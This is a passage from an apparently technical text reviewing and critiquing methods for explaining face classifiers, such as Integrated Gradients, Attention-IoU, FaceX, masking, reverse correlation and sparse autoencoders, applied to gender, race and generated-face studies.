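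Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the picture with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. It fades from the baseline to the picture in small steps, calculates the gradient for every pixel value at each step, and averages. Finally it multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel value in the picture, *x*ᵢ, and in the baseline, *x*′ᵢ:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

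Here *F* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In the example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the input a credit of 1, the full change in the output. The credits always add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough to estimate the average gradient.

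*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines how the choice of baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero. If two pixels have the same average gradient but brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, the lighter one gets nine times the credit. In research on faces, this makes black hair, dark eyebrows and dark skin seem to matter less than they do.

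There is also no single correct way to divide credit within an attribute bundle. Suppose a "female" score equals the smaller of two measurements, hair length and lip redness, so that neither can raise the score alone. The baseline has 0 for both, and the face has 1 for hair length and 3 for lip redness. Integrated Gradients gives hair length all the credit because it is the smaller number along the whole path from the baseline to the face. Another standard method, the Shapley value, raises the measurements one after the other, averages each one's effect on the score over both orders, and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same arithmetic to compare the methods and concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

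### Attention-IoU

People who inspect heat maps one at a time can easily see what they expect to see. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, replaced visual inspection with a score for the overlap between two maps. They first scale each map so that its cells add up to 1, and then calculate

*B* = Σ *M*₁*M*₂ / Σ ((*M*₁ + *M*₂) / 2)²

where both sums run over all the cells. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0.

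The maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) are both above zero only in the first cell, so the numerator of their Attention-IoU is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of the two maps is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), and its squares add up to 0.375, which is the denominator. The score is 0.25 / 0.375, or about 0.67. The ordinary measure of overlap, which divides the number of shared cells by the number of cells that either map uses, gives only one third, so an Attention-IoU of 0.67 does not mean that two thirds of the area overlaps.

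The researchers use the formula to calculate two scores. The mask score compares a Grad-CAM map with the outline of an object, such as a bird or a person's hair. The heatmap score compares a model's maps for two labels, such as "wearing lipstick" and "male", on the same picture. They also changed Grad-CAM slightly so that the map shows the evidence for whichever label the model predicted, including "not male".

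The mask score was first tested on the Waterbirds dataset, with 20 networks trained at each of several strengths of the link between bird and background. When the background was unrelated to the bird in training, the mask score for the bird was 0.72, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 81 per cent. When the background always matched the bird in training, the score fell to 0.42 and the accuracy to 21 per cent.

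The mask score fell by 42 per cent and the accuracy by 74 per cent, although Serianni and colleagues write that the fall in the score "almost exactly mirrors" the proportional fall in accuracy. The test shows that the score moves in the right direction as a network relies more on the background, but the size of a change in the score is a poor guide to the size of the bias. Waterbirds is also an easy case for an attention map, because the bird and the background are in different places. On a face, the attributes a classifier should use and those it should ignore often lie in the same small area.

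### Attributes whose maps resemble the map for gender

The team then trained classifiers for all forty CelebA attributes on a subset of 30,000 pictures in which other researchers had outlined the hair, nose, lips and other parts. For 17 attributes with a matching outline, the mask score had no strong relationship with accuracy in the worst-performing group, unlike in Waterbirds.

The heatmap scores were more informative. The table shows how closely each attribute's heatmap resembled the one for "male", and how strongly the model's predictions for the two labels correlated, ignoring the sign.

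| Attribute | Correlation with "male" | Heatmap score |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Black hair had the lowest heatmap score of any attribute, at 0.63. Any two maps for a face will overlap substantially because both concentrate on the face, so scores should be compared with one another rather than with zero.

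Lipstick can be detected from the mouth alone, but a lipstick classifier's attention maps also highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, in nearly the same proportions as the maps for "male". Serianni and colleagues suggest that the classifier partly infers lipstick from gender, which is plausible because the labels correlate strongly. However, women who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too, and the maps of a classifier that used mascara to predict lipstick would also highlight the eyes.

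The score can produce false positives, as it does for eyeglasses. Their map closely resembles the map for "male", although the two labels are only weakly correlated. To find out why, the researchers trained new gender classifiers, some only on people with glasses and others only on people without. The gender maps highlighted the eyes when the training images showed people without glasses, but mainly the mouth when they showed people with glasses. The glasses had apparently hidden the features around the eyes that indicate gender, so the original gender and glasses classifiers were using different features in the same region of the face.

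The moustache result may have a similar explanation. On pictures labelled "not male", the maps for moustache and gender had a heatmap score of 0.94, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 on pictures of men. Serianni and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on gender to decide that a woman has no moustache. But a bare upper lip is evidence that a person has no moustache and that the person is a woman, so two classifiers that each relied on the upper lip would have similar maps.

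Blond hair and wavy hair correlate about equally with gender, but the map for blond hair was more like the map for gender. Most of the difference was around the eyes. The researchers retrained the classifiers on subsets of the pictures in which the correlation between the hair label and "male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. As the correlation weakened, the heatmap score fell steadily for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair.

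They infer that an unlabelled factor links blond hair to gender. If so, balancing the numbers of blond men and women would not remove the bias. This retraining is better evidence than the maps alone, because they changed a possible cause and measured the result. It shows fairly convincingly that the counts of blond men and women do not explain the overlap, but the unlabelled factor may have nothing to do with gender, since a classifier might have another reason to use the area around the eyes.

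### Averages over the parts of a face

A finding in *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) suggests a possible explanation for the Attention-IoU result. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues trained a gender classifier on pictures in which nearly all the women and hardly any of the men were blond. The eyebrows were among the most highlighted regions, along with the hair and lips. They note that hair and eyebrows tend to have similar colours. A classifier for blond hair may therefore also use pale eyebrows as a clue, which would place part of its map near the eyes, where the gender map is also bright. Changing the number of blond men would not affect this overlap. Recolouring only the eyebrows would test the explanation.

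FaceX is a method for summarising thousands of Grad-CAM maps, which can vary a lot from picture to picture. Sarridis and colleagues trained a gender classifier to rely on lipstick, and its maps highlighted the mouth in some pictures but not in others. FaceX divides each picture into 19 regions, including the hair, skin, each eye, earrings and background. It averages the map's values over the pixels in each region, then averages the result over all the pictures that contain that region. For example, if the hair covers 10,000 pixels whose values total 1,000, its average is 0.1. If the upper lip covers 500 pixels whose values total 250, its average is 0.5, so it ranks above the hair.

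To test FaceX, the researchers planted biases in the training data. They selected CelebA pictures in which, for example, 99 per cent of the women and 1 per cent of the men wore lipstick, trained a classifier for gender or age, and checked where FaceX ranked the region linked to the planted bias. The average rank over twelve such tests was 2.25. FaceX always ranked the mouth or lips first when the bias involved smiles or lipstick. It ranked eyeglasses only sixth in the gender test, behind regions such as the eyes, eyebrows and nose.

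These ranks are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows how heavily each classifier relied on the planted attribute. A low rank could mean that the map missed the attribute or that the classifier had not learned to use it. The test with lipstick and gender is also less demanding than it looks, because the lips also ranked first in a gender classifier trained on ordinary CelebA pictures.

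When the researchers planted two attributes at once, the higher-ranked of the two regions had an average rank of 1.25, and the other had an average rank of 6.67. They think the classifiers relied on whichever attribute was easier to learn. This fits the experiments on availability, in which networks tended to rely on features that were easy to extract. A map can therefore reveal one proxy but miss another, equally predictive one that the classifier could rely on if an engineer removed the first.

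In FaceX's comparison of gender classifiers, the lips ranked first in the ordinary CelebA classifier but thirteenth in one trained on FairFace. This fits Muthukumar and colleagues' suggestion that a classifier trained on celebrities in heavy makeup learns to rely on the mouth. Earrings and necklaces ranked fourth and sixth in the FairFace classifier, so a dataset balanced by race and gender can still teach a model to use jewellery.

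FaceX also displays the small image patches with the highest heat-map values in each region. When the researchers made race almost perfectly correlated with gender in the training data, the skin region was highlighted, and the patches showed mostly dark skin. The patches show what was in the highlighted places, but they don't establish which property affected the classifier, since a patch of dark skin also has texture and lighting.

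### Generated "gay" and "straight" faces

In *Physiognomy Revisited* (October 2026), Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh applied Integrated Gradients to faces that image generators had made to look "gay" or "straight". They asked models from Google and OpenAI to edit 1,002 artificial faces so that each looked gay or straight and belonged to one of four racial groups, without adding people, flags or symbols. Google's model almost always complied, while OpenAI's still refused 17 to 30 per cent of requests after five attempts, depending on the source of the faces. Both companies' models consistently refused to say whether a person in a single picture was gay.

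The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The classifiers were right for 83 to 84 per cent of the pictures from Google's model and 87 to 88 per cent of those from OpenAI's. As a control, the researchers split the "gay" pictures into two random halves, did the same with the "straight" ones, and tested whether classifiers could tell the halves apart. Accuracy was 50 to 53 per cent, about the same as guessing.

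Cropping the pictures to the face barely lowered the accuracy, to 85 per cent, so the background was not the main clue. Expression was probably one of the clues. In a sample from OpenAI's model, mouths in the two sets differed in width and how far they were open. When the researchers kept only the middle 60 per cent of faces by mouth opening, accuracy was 72 per cent. People with equally open mouths can still differ in their smiles, hair or make-up, so the remaining signal is not necessarily face shape.

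The generated faces have no sexual orientation, so the classifiers can only have learned the generators' stereotypes. A classifier can therefore separate "gay" from "straight" faces very well without any biological difference to detect, even in pictures cropped to the face. This is relevant to the dispute over Wang and Kosinski's dating photographs, but it cannot show what distinguished the two groups in those real photographs.

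A related experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a classifier has learned. Datta and colleagues asked the generators to make people look as if they had, or did not have, a criminal record. A classifier distinguished the two sets of images from OpenAI's model with 97 per cent accuracy, but the images contained police placards and mugshot-style backgrounds. After the researchers forbade these, accuracy fell to 86 per cent.

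A simple classifier trained on embeddings from CLIP, a vision-language model, was used to find which parts of the face distinguished "gay" from "straight" pictures. The table shows each region's share of the total Integrated Gradients credit.

| Region | "Gay" pictures | "Straight" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 46.9% | 48.3% |
| Hair | 33.9% | 34.3% |
| Neck | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Ears | 3.6% | 3.4% |
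| Nose | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Eyebrows | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Mouth | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Eyes | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that skin and hair contribute most, in line with earlier research on stereotypes. But these shares, unlike the FaceX values, are not divided by the size of the region. If every pixel had the same influence, skin would still come first because it has the most pixels. In the earlier example, where the hair totalled 1,000 and the upper lip 250, the hair's share would be 80 per cent, although each pixel of the lip mattered five times as much. Size may not explain the whole ranking, since the skin's share is about 80 times that of the mouth. Hair came second here but eighteenth out of 19 in the CelebA gender classifier that FaceX examined. The two classifiers had different tasks, but the choice between totals and averages probably explains much of the difference.

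Averaging over a region can understate how much a classifier relies on one part of it. If a classifier uses only the hair that falls below the ears, dividing by the area of all the hair dilutes the result. It would be best to report both the total and the average, along with the area of each region.

The shares are also nearly the same for both sets of pictures, with the largest difference being 2 percentage points, for the neck, so they don't show what makes a generated face look "gay". Hair could have a share of 34 per cent in both columns because short hair pushes the score one way and long hair pushes it the other.

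Hair had a share of about 49 per cent for faces that looked female and 22 to 27 per cent for faces that looked male. The researchers link this to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. The stereotype may well have influenced the generators, but women's hair also tends to take up more of the picture, which would raise its share anyway. Measuring hair length in the two sets of pictures would test the stereotype's influence more directly.

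### Covering parts of the face

Masking is a simpler way to find out whether a region matters. A researcher covers part of the picture and sees whether the output changes. In *Disrupted visual input unveils the computational details of artificial neural networks*, Li and Ying (2022) used both masks and maps on seven networks they had trained to classify faces as East Asian or Caucasian. They tested the networks on 21 pictures that gradually blended an average Caucasian man into an average East Asian man. They then measured each network's balance point, the position in the series at which it was equally likely to give either answer.

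The maps, made with a variant of Grad-CAM called LayerCAM, concentrated on the eyes. Yet covering the nose with a black rectangle left all seven networks without a meaningful balance point. Covering both eyes did the same to five networks, while covering the mouth had much less effect on six.

The attention maps alone would lead a reader to underestimate the importance of the nose. The black rectangle used to cover the nose may itself have caused some of the harm, because the networks had never seen a face with a bar across the middle. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, since a rectangle of the same size over the mouth did little harm. However, all the test pictures came from a single pair of average faces, so other faces might give different results.

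When Li and Ying covered both eyes, the balance point of one network, VGG16, moved considerably, from 0.21 to 0.375. This happened to bring it close to the average of 0.36 for people who saw the whole face. Li and Ying cite that closeness as evidence that the mask hardly affected VGG16, but the network was close to the human average only after the eyes were covered.

In the last part of the study, the researchers covered everything except the eyes, the nose or the mouth. None of the networks could do the task with only one of these visible. This suggests that the networks rely on several attributes together, but they could also have failed because the pictures were mostly black.

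### Colour, shape and texture

An attention map shows which region of a picture a classifier relies on, but not which feature of that region. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that their score has this limit. Suppose one classifier responds to the redness of the lips and another to their width. For a face with wide lips and red lipstick, both maps will have a bright spot on the mouth. Removing the lipstick would change only the first classifier's score.

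Li and Ying ran the same test with the pictures in colour and in greyscale. For the DenseNet network, the map covered much the same area around the eyes and nose in both cases, but the balance point was 0.22 in greyscale and 0.34 in colour. Colour clearly affected the output, but the map barely showed this.

A bright patch on the cheek in an attention map doesn't show that a classifier uses skin tone, because the classifier could be responding to wrinkles, make-up, stubble or the shadow of a cheekbone. Testing it on matched images that differ in only one of these features could show which one it relies on.

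### Comparing the maps with human gaze

A model's map might seem more trustworthy if it resembled the places where people look. Sano, Shi and Kawabata (2024), in *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions*, compared the two for judgements of how attractive, dominant, and masculine or feminine a face looks. They tracked the eyes of 35 participants, nearly all Japanese, who looked at each face for five seconds and then rated it. They also trained small networks to predict the ratings and made Grad-CAM maps for these networks.

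People looked mostly at the eyes, nose and mouth. The networks' maps also highlighted the eyebrows, the ridges above the eyes and the chin, and did not correlate significantly with the maps of human gaze. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of map ranged from 9.85 to 22.54. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and below 1 for good computer predictions of human gaze.

Those large numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the measure rises sharply where one map is almost zero and the other is not. If half of people's gaze fell on an area that held only a billionth of the total weight in the network's map, the divergence would be about 10, however well the maps agreed elsewhere. Grad-CAM produces many such areas because it replaces negative values with zero. The lack of correlation is better evidence that the maps differ.

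It is less clear that people and networks used different features. Someone who looks at the bridge of the nose can also see the eyebrows, so gaze doesn't record everything that affects a judgement. The networks also predicted ratings only weakly for faces they had not been trained on, with average correlations of 0.43 to 0.68. Sano and colleagues made the maps with networks trained on all the pictures, including the ones being mapped, where the correlation was at least 0.97. Some of the highlighted areas may therefore have helped the networks memorise particular faces.

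Selvaraju and colleagues found a slight resemblance between Grad-CAM maps and the places where people looked in another task, answering questions about pictures. The rank correlation was 0.136, where 0 would mean no relationship. But a map doesn't have to resemble human gaze to be correct. If a classifier relies on an earring that people ignore, an accurate map will highlight the earring.

### Whether the maps are faithful to the model

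A map is faithful if it highlights the regions that substantially affect the output and no others. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a basic check that replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recounts that the check showed that the mapping method Guided Backpropagation mostly traces the edges in a picture, whatever the network has learned.

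Grad-CAM does better on this check. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, randomising the last part of the network made sharply focused Grad-CAM maps almost uniform. The maps therefore depend on the network's weights, which rules out the worst kind of failure, but they can still highlight the wrong regions.

Deletion tests, which are more demanding, remove pixels in order of their importance on the map and record how quickly the score falls. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the average score during deletion was 0.081 when pixels were removed in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 when they were removed in random order. Grad-CAM++, a later version, produced neater maps that followed the fingers closely, but it did worse on the test. When the researchers kept only the region each method highlighted, the network's confidence fell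 by an average of 97 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 54 per cent for the original Grad-CAM, which suggests that even the better map left out a lot of what the network used.

Deletion has the same problem as masking, since the score may drop only because the damaged picture is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that deletion results still depend on choices such as the size of the deleted patches and what replaces them. One remedy is to delete the highlighted pixels from the training pictures too and retrain the network. When Hooker and colleagues did this, several methods identified important pixels hardly better than a random ranking did.

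Selvaraju and colleagues' own test of Grad-CAM also supports it less than they suggest. They covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in the classifier's score with the maps. Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with these changes, which is higher than Guided Backpropagation's 0.168 but low for two measures of the same thing.

A good result for one method does not show that another is reliable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* argues that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM solve different mathematical problems and are not interchangeable. The successful checks of Grad-CAM on leaves and hands therefore give little support to Li and Ying's LayerCAM maps, or to the Integrated Gradients shares for "gay" and "straight" faces. These checks are also only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM on faces, where the important regions are smaller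 and closer together.

In the clearest kind of test of an attention map, researchers plant a shortcut whose position they know. A 2026 textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a network trained to rely on a small marker. The network correctly classified 98 per cent of test pictures with the marker and 63 per cent of those without it. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the marker in every marked picture, and on the same spot in 92 per cent of unmarked pictures. The brightest point of a simpler map based on pixel gradients fell on that spot in 56 per cent of unmarked pictures.

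The textbook considers this a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map showed that the network depended on that spot even when the marker was missing. That is reasonable if the aim is to discover a shortcut, but the map would mislead someone who wanted to know what in a particular picture caused the output. If the map highlights the mouth on a face, the classifier may have responded to lipstick or to its absence.

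## Finding a model's diagnostic attributes without listing them first

An attention map highlights a region but doesn't show what the classifier responded to there. Comparing matched images can reveal this, but only for attributes that somebody thought to vary.

Other methods look for the attributes in a model's responses to random changes, in its embedding or in its mistakes. The results still need names, and the person or system naming them can add stereotypes that the model doesn't have.

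### Reverse correlation

Psychologists use reverse correlation to find out which visual information people rely on. The experimenter adds random noise to the same neutral face thousands of times, and by chance some of the noise makes the face look slightly more male or more female. The experimenter then sorts the pictures by whether people judged them male or female, averages the noise in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Noise that had no effect on the judgments averages out, and the remaining pattern is called a classification image.

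*Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to VGG-Face, the network used in the study of dating photographs, after retraining it to classify gender. The retrained network classified 98.6 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. The neutral face was halfway between an average man's and an average woman's. The network classified 20,000 noisy versions of this face, and 16 people classified 1,000 each. The network's classification image had strong contrasts around the eyes, nose and mouth, and it correlated with the people's image at 0.73.

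The network and the people agreed mostly on which broad areas of a female face are lighter or darker, and hardly at all on fine detail. The noise consisted of light and dark waves of five sizes. The correlation was 0.87 for the widest waves, whose bands were a quarter of the picture across, but 0.11 for the narrowest. Part of the disagreement may be due to a lack of data, since only 12 of the 4,092 wave components had a statistically significant effect on the people's answers, compared with 104 for the network.

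The researchers also retrained AlexNet, which had first learned to recognise everyday objects. It classified gender with 89.3 per cent accuracy, but its classification image did not correlate with the people's (−0.04). VGG-16, which has the same design as VGG-Face but was first trained on objects, also produced a classification image unlike the people's. Song and colleagues conclude that a network needs experience of telling individuals apart before it will use the features people use.

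Another of their tests suggests a different explanation for AlexNet. They used each classification image as a template, multiplying it with 26,902 real faces to score them. VGG-Face's template separated women from men well enough to classify about 79 per cent of them correctly, assuming the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. AlexNet's template separated them only slightly, and in the wrong direction. AlexNet could not be right 89 per cent of the time if it relied on such a template, so reverse correlation probably failed to find the features it uses. Perhaps AlexNet responds differently to noisy faces than to ordinary photographs. Even for VGG-Face, the gap between the template's 79 per cent and the network's 98.6 per cent suggests that the template misses much of what the network uses.

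Reverse correlation can show that several attributes matter, but not whether a model uses them separately or only in combination. Suppose the noise makes the lips and the eyelids darker or lighter at random. One classifier adds the two changes, labels a face female if the total is darker, and picks at random if they cancel. A second labels a face female only if both are darker. Both classifiers produce a classification image with equally dark lips and eyelids, differing only in overall strength. A third labels a face female whenever the lips and eyelids are both darker or both lighter. Its classification image is blank because the dark and light cases cancel out.

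A classification image has no attribute labels, so no list of attributes can bias it. But someone has to interpret it, and a dark patch over the eyes could be eyeshadow, heavy brows or deep-set eyes. A viewer who expects women to wear make-up may well see make-up. The starting face also limits what the method can find, because adding noise to it will practically never produce an earring.

### Whether matching answers mean matching features

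A network might give the same answers as people while relying on different features. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this with computer-generated faces whose exact three-dimensional shape and surface colouring they knew. Fourteen people judged from memory how closely the faces resembled four of their colleagues. On each of 7,200 trials, a participant picked whichever of six random faces looked most like a colleague and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6.

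The researchers trained five networks that shared a basic design on about three million faces from the same generator. Three learned to classify faces or tell them apart. The other two were autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild a picture from it. For each participant and colleague, the researchers then fitted a linear model that predicted the ratings from a network's embedding.

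An autoencoder that had learned to rebuild the front view of a face from any angle predicted the ratings best. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those made directly from the three-dimensional shape of the face. Surface colouring could not predict the ratings. When the researchers used reverse correlation to reconstruct the face each participant seemed to have in mind, the same autoencoder's reconstructions were closest to the participants' reconstructions.

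However, a much simpler model, which compressed the pixels with principal component analysis and used no neural network, predicted the ratings almost as well. It fell behind only when Daube et al. tested new versions of the colleagues' faces on 12 more people. The simple model did badly when the faces were turned 30 degrees to the side, although it did slightly better than the best autoencoder on faces aged to 80. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier relies on the same attributes as people just because it agrees with them on ordinary photographs.

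The researchers fitted their linear models to human ratings, so their result shows that the autoencoders' embeddings contained the shape information people use, but not that the networks used it for their own tasks. Probes have the same limitation. The reconstructions cover the whole face and don't require anyone to name attributes in advance. However, the method estimates the effect of each measurement separately, so, like a classification image, it would miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

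### Grouping faces along a shared direction

Serna (2025), in *Latent Feature Alignment*, searches the embedding space itself. The algorithm starts with a small group of faces that have similar embeddings and averages their embeddings, giving each person equal weight. It then adds the remaining face that lies furthest in the direction of that average, recalculates the average, and repeats until no remaining face lies far enough in that direction.

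Serna tested this method on four face recognition models with two collections, CelebA and Racial Faces in the Wild, which has about 40,000 photographs in four racial groups. The groups it found were more uniform than those from k-means, a standard way to divide a collection into clusters of nearby embeddings. With the model ArcFace, two faces in the same group differed on average in 1.9 of the ten attributes labelled in Racial Faces in the Wild, compared with 2.9 for k-means. On CelebA's forty attributes, they differed in 6.4, compared with 7.7 for k-means.

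Many of the groups correspond to combinations of attributes that a researcher would be unlikely to list. The table shows how often ArcFace wrongly matched two people in the same group, for four discovered groups and for comparable groups that Serna assembled from attribute labels. The rate for a random group was 0.6 per cent.

| Group | Discovered | Assembled from labels |
|---|---|---|
| White blonde women | 5.2% | 1.6% |
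| Young Indian women | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| Indian men with turbans | 21.5% | 15.2% |
| Chinese men with moustaches, in black-and-white photographs | 31.8% | 14.5% |

The method partly guarantees the high rates in the first column. It gathers faces whose embeddings point in a similar direction, which is also what makes ArcFace falsely match two people. Suppose two embeddings of length one each extend 0.4 along the shared direction, close to the cut-off Serna used for several models on CelebA, and have nothing else in common. Their similarity is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, not far below the 0.2 that counted as a match in this test.

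The groups assembled from labels avoid this problem, but the random group is a poor comparison for them because many of its pairs mix sexes and races and are easy to tell apart. Comparing the labelled groups with one another is fairer, and the false match rate for Indian men with turbans is still nearly ten times that for White blonde women.

This method finds bundles of attributes that occur together in the embedding, but it cannot identify which of them cause the errors. Serna acknowledges that it cannot separate a person's attributes from lighting, pose or resolution. He also moved embeddings along the discovered directions and used a face generator to draw the results. Moving towards the first group made faces look more blond, young, female and White, according to an attribute classifier. Moving away also made them look younger and did not make them look less female, so these attributes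 do not simply increase one way along the direction and decrease the other.

The result also depends on the starting group. When Serna started with four different Asian women in tennis caps, the algorithm collected more people in tennis caps. When he started with a single photograph, it mostly collected people who looked like the person in it.

Naming the groups also risks misidentifying what their members have in common. To label Racial Faces in the Wild, Serna had five vision-language models vote on attributes such as ancestry, beard and headwear. The attribute list had no entry for black-and-white photographs, so someone who relied on it would describe the last group as Chinese men with moustaches, and might blame their ethnicity for errors that the old photographs had caused. High agreement among the five models would not reveal this mistake, and the models may also share stereotypes.

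### Splitting an embedding into named parts

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an embedding instead of a picture, using only a few parts from a large stock. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on embeddings from CLIP, each of which has 512 numbers. The stock contained 8,192 parts, and the autoencoder could use at most 32 of them for any one picture. Leaving out a constant, it approximates an embedding **x** as

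**x** ≈ *z*₁**w**₁ + *z*₂**w**₂ + … + *z*₈₁₉₂**w**₈₁₉₂

where each **w** is a part, or direction in the embedding, and each *z* is the amount of it in the picture. Because so few parts are active at once, each one often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

The researchers named each part after the word or phrase with the closest CLIP embedding, choosing from 15,000 common words and two-word phrases in web captions. They then trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in CelebA from CLIP embeddings. The classifier's score is approximately the sum of *z*ᵢ(**w**ᵢ·**θ**) over all the parts, where **θ** is its list of coefficients, so a part with a large **w**ᵢ·**θ** raises the score strongly whenever it is present.

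With a standard sparse autoencoder, the parts that raised the "blonde" score most had names such as "cactus" and "polar bear". The naming step failed because many parts responded only to pictures or only to text, and a part that responds only to pictures has no good match among words. Kaushik and colleagues therefore trained another version on pictures paired with their captions, and penalised it for using different parts for a picture and its caption. Its top parts for "blonde" included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", but also "golden retriever".

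They take this as a suggestion that the classifier uses gender, which fits the well-known correlation between blond hair and gender in CelebA. But these names could appear even if the classifier ignored gender completely. Let **b** be a direction for blond hair and **g** an unrelated direction for femininity, each of length one, and suppose the autoencoder has learned a part for blonde women:

**w** = 0.8**b** + 0.6**g**

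If the classifier uses only hair colour, **θ** = **b** and **w**·**θ** = 0.8. The part called "blonde woman" therefore ranks near the top of the list, although the classifier gives femininity no weight.

A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a bundle of attributes as a single part, but the classifier may respond to only one of them. A comparable part for blond men would help identify which one. If that part raised the score less for the same amount of blond hair, the classifier would probably be using gender.

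The vocabulary may cause a similar error. Web captions probably mention blonde women much more often than blond men, and the spelling "blonde" is traditionally feminine. If "blond man" is not among the available phrases, even a part that encodes only hair colour might be labelled "blonde woman". The stereotype would then come from the captions or from CLIP, not from the classifier.

The new version still matches pictures to words imperfectly. When the researchers identified objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by comparing the parts active for a picture with those active for each label, accuracy was 37 per cent. It was 30 per cent with the standard version and 69 per cent with the original embeddings. (Engineers also use sparse autoencoders to remove bias, which the next section covers.)

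### Learning from a classifier's mistakes

Errors can help separate the attributes a classifier should use from the others. Suppose a classifier labels a blond man "not blond". His hair is already blond, so the change that would have corrected the label is likely to be something else, such as longer hair. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The method needs pictures with the correct label for the task, but no labels for gender, make-up or any other suspected cause.

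For each label, the method cuts small patches from the pictures that received it and splits their embeddings into about ten recurring parts, or concepts. It then takes each misclassified picture and uses the gradient to calculate how its embedding should change to correct the error. Finally, it checks which concepts appear or disappear as a result. The bias score of a concept for a given label is

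*S* = ½(*E*₁ + *E*₂)

where *E*₁ is the share of wrongly rejected pictures in which the correction adds the concept, minus the share in which it removes it. *E*₂ is the share of wrongly accepted pictures in which the correction removes the concept, minus the share in which it adds it. If the correction adds long hair to 70 of 100 blond people wrongly labelled "not blond", and removes it from 50 of 100 dark-haired people wrongly labelled "blond", with no changes the other way, the score is ½(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.6. The researchers treat any concept above 0.55 as a likely bias.

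The gradient carries less information than one might expect. The method corrects the embedding just before the classifier's last step, which is a weighted sum. With only two labels, the classifier's coefficients therefore determine the direction of the correction, which is the same for every picture with a given kind of error. Differences between pictures come from how far the correction goes and which concepts were present beforehand. The method is close to reading off the coefficients, as Kaushik and colleagues did, and then checking them against the classifier's mistakes.

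It worked well on Waterbirds, where the concepts above the threshold were on average more than 80 per cent background. Removing them from the embedding raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 46 to 64 per cent, while removing the same number of random concepts did not help.

Vitry and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair on CelebA pictures in which hair colour and gender were strongly linked. The method flagged about three concepts per network. These included hair that seemed to be grouped by length or shape, lips together with facial hair, eyes with make-up, and dark or blue backgrounds. None of the flagged concepts correlated with gender above 0.4, and the statistically significant correlations averaged only 0.16.

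The researchers suggest that gender is spread over the face, so no single patch can capture it. This is plausible, since nine weak attributes can together identify a group that none of them identifies well alone. The method may have found several attributes that belong together without being able to show that they do.

Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy in the worst-performing group on CelebA from 43 to 54 per cent. That group was probably blond men, of whom the test set contained only 180, so the gain amounts to about 19 more people classified correctly. Removing random concepts gave 45 per cent on average, but that result varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak evidence that the method's choice of concepts mattered.

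On handwritten digits whose colours correlated with the correct answer, the method identified the colours well, but removing them lowered the worst-performing group's accuracy from 31 per cent to between 15 and 30 per cent, depending on which pictures the researchers used to find the concepts. The researchers think colour and shape were too entangled to separate. The method also flagged one or two concepts on average in networks trained on digits without any link to colour, so a score above 0.55 does not prove bias. It also depends on the classifier's mistakes, so it has little data to use when there are few.

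An automatic image labeller suggested names for the concepts. For one of the blond-hair concepts it returned "human hair", "hair" and "hair wig", which don't show whether colour, length or texture matters. The researchers inferred length and shape by looking at the patches. They also noted that the dark backgrounds, which correlated with men, matched social stereotypes. The labeller had returned only "black", other colours and "sky", so the researchers supplied the social meaning themselves. Their interpretation may be right, but the correlation could also arise if photographers tended to use dark backdrops for men.

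### Asking a language model what to test

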